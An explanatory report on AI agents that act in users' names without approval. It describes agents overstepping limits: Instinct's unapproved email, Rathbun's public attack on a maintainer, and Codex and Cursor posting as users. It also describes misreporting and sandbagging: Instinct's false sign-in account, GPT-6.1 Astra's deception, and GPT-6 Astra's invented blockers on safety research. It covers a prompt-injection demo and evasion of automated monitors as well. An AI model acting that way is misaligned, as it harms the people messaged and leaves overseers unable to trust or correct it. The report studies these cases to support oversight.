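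The agent described its new rule as showing a plan, getting explicit approval and then executing, with "no autonomous bulk operations" on email, messages, calendar or anything external. The approval requirement would cover a single email to a landlord, but the phrase about bulk operations might lead a model to treat single messages as exempt, although one message can do more harm than archiving a few hundred newsletters. The agent that broke the earlier rule also wrote this one, and it can edit the rule again unless the harness protects the file. The rule is a useful reminder, but it does not prevent a command from running without Yue's approval.

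### Approval rules in shared skills

Yue knew which instruction she had given, but her search for "be proactive" lines shows how hard it can be to know what else an agent has been told. Installed skills make this harder. For their October study, Sanko and Tian started from 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public code repositories. They removed duplicates and other unsuitable files, then searched the remaining skills for 36 patterns of wording related to oversight. They labelled 2,097 of the matching lines by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest.

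Tightening is more common than loosening. About 16.9% of the skills contain a line that adds or protects human control, nearly three times the one in seventeen with a line that reduces it. The hand-labelled lines fall into nine categories:

| What the line concerns | Example of loosening | Share of loosening lines | Share of tightening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission flags | Run a command with an option that answers yes to every prompt | 33.9% | 2.4% |
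| Confirmation | Proceed without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep going until the work is done | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Skip the checks before saving code | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Automatic action | Save finished work without a request | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Transparency | Do not announce each change | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| Consequential action | Feel free to publish | 3.0% | 20.2% |
| Invocation as approval | Treat the start of the skill as consent | 1.5% | 0.0% |
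| Precedence | Override all other instructions | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Lines about approval are especially likely to tighten oversight. These shares and the overall rates imply that about 17% of the lines that matched the search require a confirmation and under 4% remove one. The large majority of lines about stopping loosen oversight instead. An instruction to keep going could make an agent harder to interrupt, but Sanko and Tian studied the wording of skills, not how agents behave after loading them. Their search also missed many relevant lines, and it missed more of the tightening ones than the loosening ones.

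The balance changes among the lines that people copy most, where withholding information from the user is the most common form of loosening, at 22.6%. People who adapt a skill seldom change its oversight lines, which stay the same in 93.4% of edited copies. An approval rule in a skill is no more reliable than the one in Yue's message, because the skill's text also enters the conversation and can be lost when the conversation is summarized.

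Software that scans skills for danger is poor at finding these lines. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners, and the better one, with help from a language model, caught 46% of the lines that loosened control. Nearly a quarter of its warnings were about lines that tightened control, such as an instruction never to overwrite a file silently. When they asked the same language model directly about oversight, it caught 61%, with far fewer false alarms. An operator who installs a skill for email could ask a model the same question, but it would still be wise to read the file.

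## Instinct: an unapproved email and an inaccurate account of what was done

Instinct is a personal agent that people text or call as they would a human assistant. Its developer is Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco startup led by Noah Shinn, a former researcher at the customer service AI company Sierra. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* reports that Instinct grew from about 200 friends and relatives to more than 100,000 users by mid-September 2026, a figure The Information got from an unnamed source. In August, every user received five invitations to give away. That month, several early testers posted complaints on X.

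Instinct works on its own computer in the cloud and uses stored credentials to reach connected accounts. Its main appeal is that it finishes jobs. *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that one user counted 15 completed jobs in five days, including lowering a cable bill. When a website blocked a purchase for another user, the investor Anish Acharya, Instinct reset the password on its own and carried on. Although Zeeb writes for Vellum, which sells a rival assistant, he lists the password reset among Instinct's strengths, and the complaints about Instinct concern much the same behaviour.

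### Katie Jacobs Stanton's email

Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that the night before, the agent had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She told the agent that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. Her post, which Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table* reproduces, leaves out who received the email, what she had asked the agent to do and how she found out. Instinct was working at level 7 of the automation scale if it reported the email promptly, or at level 8 or 9 if she came across the email in her Sent folder.

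She didn't quote any explanation from the agent. TechCrunch first reported the complaints, and Spear Street did not respond to it before publication. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, the company later said it took the testers' security concerns seriously and had changed Instinct to block certain actions. That suggests the company saw something to fix, but the statement doesn't confirm Stanton's account or identify the blocked actions.

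Her account is still fairly good evidence. She is a named user describing her own mailbox, she called the email harmless when she could have made it sound worse, and the company has not contradicted her in any of these reports. The many articles about it add little because they are based on the same post. The email itself and her settings at the time would add much more.

Whether the email was unauthorised depends on what counts as authorisation. Stanton had connected her email, so the agent could send messages from it. She had also formally accepted Instinct's terms of service, which appoint it as the user's agent, with authority to enter into binding agreements, and make the user responsible for the consequences. But according to Al Bayan, she expected the agent to check with her before sending anything, and nothing in her account of the incident suggests that she had chosen a standing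 permission, as Matt Robb had with Muse.

According to Zeeb, the company's Privacy Notice warns that the risks include unintended communications, unintended payments and the disclosure of sensitive information. This is more candid than many such documents, but the warning only helps users decide whether to connect an account and doesn't give them a chance to stop a particular email.

The email did no harm, but that does not show that Instinct would have held back a harmful one. Instinct may have classified the message as low-risk and would have requested approval for a more serious one, as Meta intends Muse to do. Or nothing may have checked the message, in which case a damaging email could have gone out the same way. Stanton could not tell from the result which had happened, and she cautiously concluded that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero."

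Another tester, Hello Patient co-founder Alex Cohen, showed that an incoming email could make Instinct act. He emailed malicious instructions to his own inbox, and Instinct followed them and returned a summary of his open tasks. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text containing instructions as part of its work and the model treats them as if they came from the user. Nothing connects Cohen's result with Stanton's email. A real attacker would want the summary sent to an outside address, and requiring approval for outgoing mail would give the user a chance to refuse.

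### Claire Vo's email summary

Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. At 2 p.m., Instinct sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked how that was possible, the agent replied that it had stored her emails in plain text so it could search them later.

The answer could be checked against Vo's data export, the copy of stored data that a user can download from the company. Zeeb reports that Vo found the full text of messages in it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* adds that the last stored email apparently dated from before the disconnection. Instinct therefore most likely wrote the summary from copies it already held. The database states that continued access to Vo's Gmail was not confirmed.

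Some retellings missed that distinction. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an incident monitor entry whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, says Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". It also refers to Stanton's one email as "emails". The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), an anonymous blog post that is otherwise harsh on the company, describes Vo's case more carefully and concludes that disconnecting did not affect the copies inside Instinct.

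Ordinarily, when a user disconnects an agent from Gmail, the access token stops working and Google refuses the agent's next request. Google cannot delete mail that the agent's company has already copied to its own servers, though users can easily mistake disconnecting the agent for removing those copies.

After a user disconnected a service, Instinct's terms still allowed the company to use data it had already indexed, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*. Peter Yang, a product designer, reported that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records when he asked, and that the team later added a deletion tool to the settings.

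The company updated its privacy policy on November 17, and what happens to data after a user disconnects an account now depends on which service it came from. For Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Instinct promises to stop using and keeping data it obtained directly from the account, unless the law requires otherwise. For other services, disconnecting stops Instinct from receiving new data, but it may keep what it has already collected, including anything in the conversation history. The user has to request deletion separately.

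So under the new policy, Instinct should delete Vo's stored emails when she disconnects. It is less clear whether the policy covers the summary, which Instinct wrote from her emails and sent to her in their chat. A company could reasonably argue that it did not obtain this text "directly" from Google, and Al Bayan's description of the policy does not resolve the point. An email summary can contain the most sensitive part of the original, so a user who is leaving would be wise to delete the conversation too.

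Instinct does not train its models on data that comes directly from Google Workspace, but it may train them on some other information. Users can opt out of future training, except for content sent to safety review, and the company may keep using models it has already trained on their data.

Someone who wants Instinct out of their email therefore has to disconnect the account and also delete the stored data. A columnist who tested several agents gives similar advice in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, telling readers to wipe the agent's memory as well. A user can roughly check the deletion with Vo's method, by downloading another export and looking for old messages, but this only works if the export is complete. Deleting the data also limits what the agent can reveal to other people. Once Stanton had disconnected her account, Instinct could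 no longer send email from it, but an agent with its own phone number and a store of old mail could still mention the contents of that mail in a call or a text.

### Mehdi Jamei's login code

Jamei, another early tester, found that Instinct took a login code from an inbox he had connected and then gave an inaccurate account of how it had signed in.

Many websites email a short code to anyone who tries to sign in, on the assumption that only the account's owner can read it, but an agent with access to the inbox can read it too. Anita Kirkovska, another tester, reported that Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant booking on Resy, which supports that part of Jamei's account. An agent that is allowed to read email can therefore get into any account that sends codes or password-reset links to that address. Read-only access would have protected Summer Yue's inbox from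 deletions, but it doesn't prevent this, because the agent only has to read one message.

Using the code may well have been part of completing the task. The false description is a separate problem because a user who is told that the agent used another method to sign in has no reason to check what it can do with the inbox.

When a user asks an agent "How did you sign in?", the model generates a new answer from whatever remains of the conversation. If the steps of the sign-in are still there, the answer will often be right, but compaction may have removed them. Acharya describes Instinct as having a top-level agent that hands out tasks, so a different agent may have signed in. The agent that talks to the user might then have received only "signed in successfully", with no mention of an email.

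The model will usually answer anyway. Suppose a user asks how the agent got into a restaurant site, and the model has only that short result to go on. A likely answer is "I used your saved login," because agents often sign in with saved credentials. That would be a reasonable guess, but it reads like a memory, so the user can end up with a false belief even if nobody intended to deceive them.

It is unclear whether this happened to Jamei. The model may have had access to the correct steps and still described them wrongly, and the wording of its answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Laboratory tests such as those on GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview are better suited to that question because researchers can compare a model's report with what it did.

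Instinct gave Vo an explanation that matched her data export, but it gave Jamei one that was wrong. Muse was also wrong when it told Jason Aten that it had only seen his notifications. Asking the agent again is a poor test of whether its explanation is accurate, because the second answer is also newly generated text, and the first is now part of the conversation. An apology or a confident tone isn't evidence that the explanation is right or wrong.

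According to the Hindustan Times column, Instinct offered no live view of its browser and no way to take it over, unlike the other agents tested. Watching the agent work would help a little, and without a live view the user depends more on what the agent writes afterwards.

### What a log from the mail provider would have settled

An action log doesn't depend on what the agent later tells its user. When Instinct's harness requests a message from Gmail, Gmail can immediately record the time, the program that requested it and the message opened. For Jamei, the useful entry would show Instinct opening the message with the code shortly before the sign-in, so an account that left out the inbox would be clearly incomplete.

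The same kind of log would have helped Stanton and Vo, though it would not have answered everything.

| Tester | What the mail provider's log could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stanton | Which program sent the email, when and to whom | Whether she had allowed it, knowingly or not |
| Vo | Whether Instinct requested any mail after 11 a.m. | Which copies the company still held |
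| Jamei | Whether and when Instinct opened the message with the code | Whether it entered the code on the website |

The missing information is in other records. Instinct's harness could log whether it had asked Stanton for approval and what she answered. The website Jamei's agent signed in to could record that someone had entered an emailed code. A good log for users would combine these entries, showing the sign-in on one line and where the code came from on the next.

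Few people can see anything so detailed. The Sent folder partly covers the first row of the table, since it shows the message, the recipient and the time. Consumer mail services generally show which programs have access to an account, but not which messages each program opened. The company behind the agent can see more, because every request passes through its harness. But if only the company can read the log, the user has to trust the company's account instead of the agent's.

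Logs seldom show why something happened. An entry would show Stanton when an email was sent, but not whether the agent had misread a request or followed an instruction in someone else's message. The agent's explanation may be a helpful lead, but it is also generated text, so it makes sense to establish the actions from the log before asking the agent about them.

### Three less certain reports

Three other reports from 2026 concern messages sent in a user's name by better-known products. None is as solid as Stanton's.

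One report, from January, concerns text messages sent by Google's Gemini. A text thread can prove that a message was sent, but it would look the same if the user had approved a draft by accident or if Gemini had mistaken a stray remark for approval. The report is therefore weak evidence that Gemini sent anything without permission, though it is better evidence that people can be surprised by what their assistant sends. An investigator would need Google's record of the request and any confirmation to determine whether the user gave permission.

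The August report about ChatGPT's Mac integration with Messages, Apple's texting app, has a similar weakness. A message sent through the app appears as the user's own, whether a person or a program wrote it. The ChatGPT conversation might show a request to send the message, and OpenAI's log could show whether the user had approved it or had earlier chosen "Allow all actions". Without those records, the report is a reason to check the setting but not proof that ChatGPT ignored it.

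The September allegation that ChatGPT sent an email to the FBI has the weakest support. The original post has been removed, so readers can no longer examine it or any evidence that came with it, and later retellings cannot make up for that. The removal does not show that the story was false, because people delete posts for many reasons, including unwelcome attention. If the email went out through a connected account, a copy should be in the Sent folder, and its headers might identify the program that sent it. Until someone produces that copy, the allegation is too poorly supported to count as an incident.

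## MJ Rathbun: an operator who followed the agent through its blog

The coding agent MJ Rathbun is much better documented, since it did nearly all its work in public. On February 11, 2026, it published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. The post, the agent's comments and the times of its actions were visible on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Its exchanges with its operator were private, and the only accounts of them come from the operator and the agent.

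### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to it by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each one.

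Rathbun's pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's second blog post about the affair, gives the speed-up as 36%. Shambaugh closed the request because the maintainers had reserved the task for human beginners. He later explained that writing up the task had taken him longer than doing it would have, and that the point was to let a newcomer learn from it. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

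The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words calling him a prejudiced gatekeeper who felt threatened by AI. Some of the details were made up. It published the post on its website and left a link under the closed pull request. An apology dated the same day, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, begins "I crossed a line". But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

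### An agent told not to ask

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. They describe the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it with OpenClaw, the same program that trashed Summer Yue's mail, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data out of the agent's reach but did not protect the people the agent might write about.

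The operator had the agent set up cron jobs, which are tasks a computer runs automatically at set times. The agent used them to check for mentions of its name, look for projects, write code, open pull requests and answer comments. It also managed the schedule itself, so it could work for days without the operator starting or approving anything.

The operator told the agent to blog often so that they "could just read what it was doing" instead of getting messages. Their messages to the agent were mostly short questions, such as what code it had fixed or whether there were any blog updates. When the agent told them about a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

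That answer worked as a standing permission. When the agent first brought a comment to the operator, the operator had a chance to decide on the reply, which is close to level 5 on the automation scale. Afterwards the agent replied on its own, which is level 8 because the operator had to check the blog to find out. The operator's permission covered any reply to anyone, so it was much broader than Matt Robb's "allow always", which applied to one template in one marketplace.

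The news reached the operator through the blog and also from the agent itself, which messaged them about the negative reactions after posting its link. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that it remains unclear why they then let the agent run for six days.

Oversight of the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, also depended on after-the-fact reports, because the agent could edit the file as long as it told the operator about any change. The file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but the operator did not know when they had appeared or changed. The agent may have edited them without reporting it, or the operator may have missed the report. The operator may also have written the lines and forgotten. If the harness had kept dated copies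 of the file, anyone could have checked when the lines appeared or changed.

### Did the operator order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved and a person wrote it or had a chatbot write it. These estimates are the judgement of one person, the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence for each.

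The activity record is the strongest evidence that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. No single person could plausibly have done that by hand, but the record doesn't rule out someone giving the agent one instruction in the eighth hour. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh acknowledged that someone might have steered the agent part of the time.

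The main source for those private exchanges is the operator, who has an obvious interest in appearing hands-off. They deny telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and deny reading the post beforehand. Between these denials, they write "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably omitting a "not" by mistake. The agent also wrote in a comment that its operator gave it guidance only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

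*No One to Blame* (2026) tries out a checklist for accountability gaps on OpenClaw and this incident. When public documents show no sign of a condition, the paper records it as "not detected" rather than absent. The title of the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1373*, includes the word "allegedly".

Shambaugh thinks it matters little to people in his position whether the operator ordered the attack, since harassment that takes so little effort is bad either way. It matters more for oversight, because better reporting would have changed nothing if the operator had ordered it. The rest of this discussion assumes the more likely version, in which the operator found out afterwards.

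### When the report is the harmful act

*Two Hours of War* seems accurate about what the agent did. It lists the research into Shambaugh, the "scathing" post, the upload and the comment with the link, and mentions that the first link was wrong. One line reads "Made it a permanent public record". The claims about Shambaugh's ego were baseless, but an operator who read the page would have known what had happened. Researchers have studied false reporting in GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, but that was not the problem here.

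The operator had chosen to receive the agent's reports on a public website. The attack was itself a blog post, so it became available to the operator and everyone else at the same time. Even an operator who reloaded the page every minute could only have taken the post down quickly, but not prevented its publication. By contrast, when an agent emails a landlord and then reports to its user, the user may learn of the email shortly before the landlord reads it.

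The longer the agent's post stayed up, the less deleting it would have repaired. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article containing quotations that an AI tool had fabricated and attributed to him, and had to retract it. Deleting the post would not have changed those commenters' opinions or the article.

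Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He told Weiss a month later that he did not consider the post libellous and that it hadn't bothered him personally, though he worried about people who might read and believe it. He was unusually well prepared, since he had recognised the author as an agent and knew how such programs worked. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the post could have found it much more distressing.

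The agent wrote each post as a file and then ran a second command to upload it. Holding that command for approval would have been a small change to the harness, and it would have let the operator read the posts before they became public. It is doubtful that this operator would have read them, given how they answered the agent's earlier questions.

### How many errors can reports undo?

A simple model helps to compare reports with approval gates. Suppose an agent sends *n* messages, and a share *e* of them contain an error that matters. The agent reports some of these errors and the user notices the report; call that share of the errors *q*. Of the errors the user notices, a share *r* can still be reversed by then. The user therefore undoes *n·e·q·r* errors, and the number left standing is

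*n·e·(1 − q·r)*.

If an agent sends 200 messages (*n*) with an error rate of 1% (*e*), it makes two errors. If the user notices 80% of them (*q*) and can still reverse a tenth of those (*r*), *q·r* is 0.08 and 1.84 errors remain uncorrected. With an approval gate that catches a share *c* of the errors, *n·e·(1 − c)* remain. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Arrangement | Errors left standing, out of 2 |
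|---|---|
| Reports, with 80% noticed and 10% of those reversible | 1.84 |
| Reports, with every error noticed and 10% reversible | 1.80 |
| Approval gate that catches 60% | 0.80 |
| Approval gate that catches 5% | 1.90 |
| Approval gate that catches 60%, followed by the first kind of report | 0.74 |

Making the reports perfect hardly helps, because most of the errors can't be repaired by the time the user hears of them. A gate does better than reports if it catches more than *q·r* of the errors, which is 8% in this example, but a user with approval fatigue may well catch fewer. The attentive user in the table reads 200 messages to catch 1.2 errors, or about one for every 167 approvals, and it would be natural to stop reading carefully long before that. At a catch rate of 5%, the user approves 2,000 messages for each error caught and would have done slightly better with reports alone.

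The result depends mostly on *r*, which varies a great deal between actions. If 90% of wrongly deleted emails are still in the trash when the user notices, the same reports leave only 0.56 errors out of two, fewer than the attentive gate leaves. So it could make sense to let an agent tidy an inbox and report afterwards, but to hold every outgoing message for approval. A short delay before sending would raise *r* for messages too.

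The model counts a wrong date and a public attack as one error each, although the errors that can't be reversed may also be the worst. The last row of the table assumes that errors that get past the gate are as easy to notice and undo as the others. Every row also assumes that the user acts on what they learn. Rathbun's operator learned of the trouble and could change the website, since they posted their statement there, but the attack stayed up.

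### What a late report is still good for

The formula also covers only one batch of messages, but much of a report's value comes from preventing errors in the next batch. Suppose the reports on the first 200 messages lead the user to find a bad setting, and fixing it halves the error rate. The next 200 messages then contain one error instead of two, and 0.92 errors remain uncorrected instead of 1.84. That reduction is several times larger than the 0.16 errors the user undid in the first batch. Robb made this kind of fix when Muse's bad news about the keyboard led him to forbid any pickup he had not agreed to. The instruction "You should act more professional" is weaker because it doesn't specify whether the agent may write about named people, or whether someone should read such a post first.

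Reports also let people correct or apologize for messages they wouldn't otherwise know about. Rathbun's apology told readers of its website that the attack had been "personal and unfair", which had some value to Shambaugh even though it took the agent no effort to write. The operator's apology began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", a strange condition given that Shambaugh had already described the harm publicly.

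The public trail was most useful for accountability. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, which allowed Shambaugh to establish the 59-hour run. GitHub had recorded those times, so this part of the evidence did not depend on the agent's honesty. When Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, he also asked GitHub to keep the account online, including the attack, so that people could see what had happened.

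However, the available evidence identified only the agent. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to the email provider, and perhaps more after that. The question of who would be legally responsible hardly arises until someone identifies the operator.

### The agent's name or the user's

Rathbun at least presented itself as an agent. Shambaugh considers this lucky, because he never had to fear that an unhinged person was behind the rant.

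Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, had a gentler experience in late February, when he received an email about one of his papers. The email's second paragraph introduced the sender as Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, had built the agent in 306 lines of code and told it to decide for itself what to do. The agent also wrote to two other researchers. Shevlin could decide how seriously to take a program's interest in his work, and he chose to reply.

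Shevlin's reply got no answer because the agent could not read it. The student took most of a month to come forward, so for weeks Shevlin did not know who was behind the email. He also could not be sure that an agent had written it. Landymore pointed out at the time, in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him*, that a person could have prompted the agent to write the email, or written it without one. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two similar emails in September. When a reader suspected a human hoax, Schneier replied "Possibly" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

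Signing a message honestly doesn't make it welcome either. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* reports that an agent asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord for money to keep it running. On Christmas Day 2025, agents in a project called AI Village sent unsolicited thank-you emails to people including the programmer Rob Pike. Willison found that their goal for the day was "Do random acts of kindness." The recipients still had to open the messages and work out what they were.

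Operators also have some incentive to hide that an agent is an AI. One of the agents that wrote to Schneier said its operator had forbidden it to use the operator's identity or to claim to be human when sincerely asked. It had declared itself an AI in everything it posted, and reported that websites blocked it just as they block programs that don't. An operator who wants results could conclude that the agent would get further under a person's name.

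That happened to a user of the coding tool Cursor without any such plan. In *Prevent Cursor's ability to act as me and DM co-workers*, a post on the company's forum, the user describes pointing a Cursor agent to some pull requests that it couldn't open. The agent worked out who had written them, which the user hadn't mentioned, and sent that colleague a direct message on Slack, a workplace chat service, in the user's name. The message got the question answered, but the user found it "entirely unexpected and frankly not completely welcome" and asked for a setting that would prevent it without relying on written rules. This is a single user's account, but it is plausible, and the user doesn't claim serious harm.

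If the colleague had replied with a question or taken offence, the user would have had to handle a conversation they hadn't started. Shevlin knew from the email that he might be writing back to a program, and he could ignore the message without being rude to anyone he knew.

In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, a developer describes a more public case. He had left OpenAI's coding agent Codex working overnight on a program that kept stalling in Wokwi, an electronics simulator. When the agent got stuck, it used his account to file a report on Wokwi's public GitHub page. The report was competent, with logs and steps to reproduce the problem, but he had never approved it. When Wokwi's maintainer later asked whether he had solved the problem, he had to explain that he had left an agent running. The maintainer was understanding.

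When an agent sends messages in a user's name, it misleads recipients about who wrote them, but their replies reach the user, who can correct the mistake. The Wokwi maintainer got a direct answer from the person responsible, but Shambaugh never got one. An agent with its own account can avoid misleading recipients and still let them reach the person responsible, if the account names that person and gives a working address for replies.

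The developer proposes separate accounts for agents, visible labels, and human approval before anything is made public: "agents can draft; humans publish." Rathbun already had a separate account, but it had no approval step and no named person behind it. This probably made the operator less careful. If the attack had appeared under their own name, they would have had a strong reason to read it that day and take it down.

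## GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview: whether an agent's reports can be trusted

MJ Rathbun described its actions accurately, while Instinct gave Mehdi Jamei a false account of how it had used his login code. Two cases can't show how often agents misreport their work. AI companies can learn more by running a model through thousands of tasks before release and comparing its reports with records of what it did. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a new model from the public because of internal test results, partly because of how the model reported its work.

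### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", staying within the limits the user has set. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

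The same model had become better at finishing tasks. It showed less "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) describes it as taking shortcuts to an easy answer. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to find the right balance between an agent pushing through obstacles and keeping within its permitted scope. GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it told users about its work.

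The same trade-off applies to an email assistant. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a refund from an airline, and the airline's website requires a code that it has just emailed to the user. A lazy agent stops and reports that it could not sign in, while a persistent one opens the inbox and takes the code. Training that rewards getting the refund favours persistence, whether the obstacle is a slow website or a limit the user wanted to keep. But rewarding the agent for stopping at every obstacle makes it lazy again.

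This explains the problem with scope better than the problem with reporting. There is no obvious reason why an agent that gets more done should describe its work less accurately. Honest reports of overstepping may reduce the model's reward during training while vague ones don't, but Jain's published remarks don't identify a cause. OpenAI planned to look for one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it would keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour, to reward correct behaviour.

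The trade-off is not inevitable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The next generation apparently improved on only one of these counts, at the expense of the other.

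Most public information about the decision comes from Jain's interview. OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company had reasons to look careful that autumn, after its agents broke into several outside systems, but it had little to gain from calling its own model deceptive. The coverage gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model's reports had become.

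### The models OpenAI released instead

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of the tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to OpenAI, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agentic work, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The evaluations on which they did about as well presumably include those for staying within scope. If so, OpenAI had largely fixed the scope problem but not the reporting problem.

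The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the older model that OpenAI released, rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. GPT-6.2's reports could therefore be better than GPT-6.1 Astra's and still be worse than those users already had. OpenAI evidently considered this decline acceptable for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception" (programmers call anything that stops work a blocker).

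It can matter a good deal if an agent sends a message and leaves an obstacle out of its report. Suppose an agent writes to a landlord about a broken boiler and can't find the lease, so it guesses which clause makes the landlord responsible. If it reports only that it has sent the letter, the user has no reason to check the clause. If it also mentions the missing lease, the user can check the clause and send any correction that afternoon.

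GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. These results may understate the problem if the model behaves better under test than in ordinary use.

### Obstacles that did not exist

OpenAI had already found a different fault in GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered dots when they launched. Some OpenAI researchers were using the model for safety research, such as testing whether other models could evade monitoring. According to the company's November 4 notice, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported blockers that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

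One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI first noticed the pattern on August 20, two weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The company's automated monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

To test whether the model was simply bad at these tasks, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The two versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden list of criteria to measure how much of the work the model completed. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the criteria when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research.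 GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

OpenAI then removed sessions step by step to see where the gap came from:

| Sessions compared | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without reasoning that states an intention to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without reasoning that expresses even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

"Reasoning" means the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working on a task, before it answers. Removing the sessions where the model stated an intention to withhold help hardly changed the gap, so searching the reasoning only for such statements would have missed most of the problem. Ethical doubt was a much better sign of poor work. That doesn't prove the doubt caused the poor work, since removing the sessions with ethical doubt may also have removed the tasks that looked most dangerous.

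Records of OpenAI employees' daily use of Codex come closer to measuring the honesty of reports than the 10% and 16% figures, which measure completed work. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. Both rates are probably too low, because the experiment showed that the model could do less without stating such a decision.

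The lower figure may be more relevant to ordinary users, because it shows that the behaviour also occurred outside safety research. As an illustration, at a rate of 0.11%, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would encounter a case about every six weeks. The rate for email could be quite different, because OpenAI measured technical work by its own staff.

In one case from the notice, a researcher asked the model to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. The model left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A user outside OpenAI had already complained in September of subtle mistakes in their videos for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, but not in their videos for a youth arts charity. The user admits to disliking OpenAI, so the comparison is weak evidence, though it fits the later finding.

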